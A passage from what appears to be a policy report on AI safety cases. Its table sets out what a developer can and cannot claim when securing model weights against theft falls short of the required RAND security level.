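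A developer whose safety argument relies on filters and vetted users needs secure weights for that argument to hold, whichever policy is better for the world. If the developer agrees with Gomes, it should show that the model is safe in anyone's hands and then publish it.

### Matching the response to the gap

The table assumes that the developer has listed its files and chosen the attackers its claim must exclude. If the weights already exist, the developer can no longer delay training and has to protect the weights, delete them or accept the remaining risk.

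| What the developer finds | Defensible options | What it cannot claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tested the security | Test before release, and treat weight security as an assumption until then | Any RAND security level |
| Security is good enough, except for a few files | Delete those files or move them, and suspend the case until this is done | That all the listed weights are secure |
| The range for the chance of theft extends above the limit, as with Model A | Fix the weakest site and test again, or state the higher risk and ask for a new decision | That the original limit holds |
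| Security is one level short, such as SL3 where the claim needs SL4 | Move the most dangerous models to stronger systems, delay until security improves, narrow the claim if other evidence covers the excluded attackers, or filter the data if retraining tests support it | That keeping the model internal closes the gap |
| Security is two levels short, such as SL3 where the claim needs SL5 | Show that the weights lack the dangerous ability, or don't train the model; a developer that proceeds anyway should disclose the gap | That the model is safe from the most capable states |
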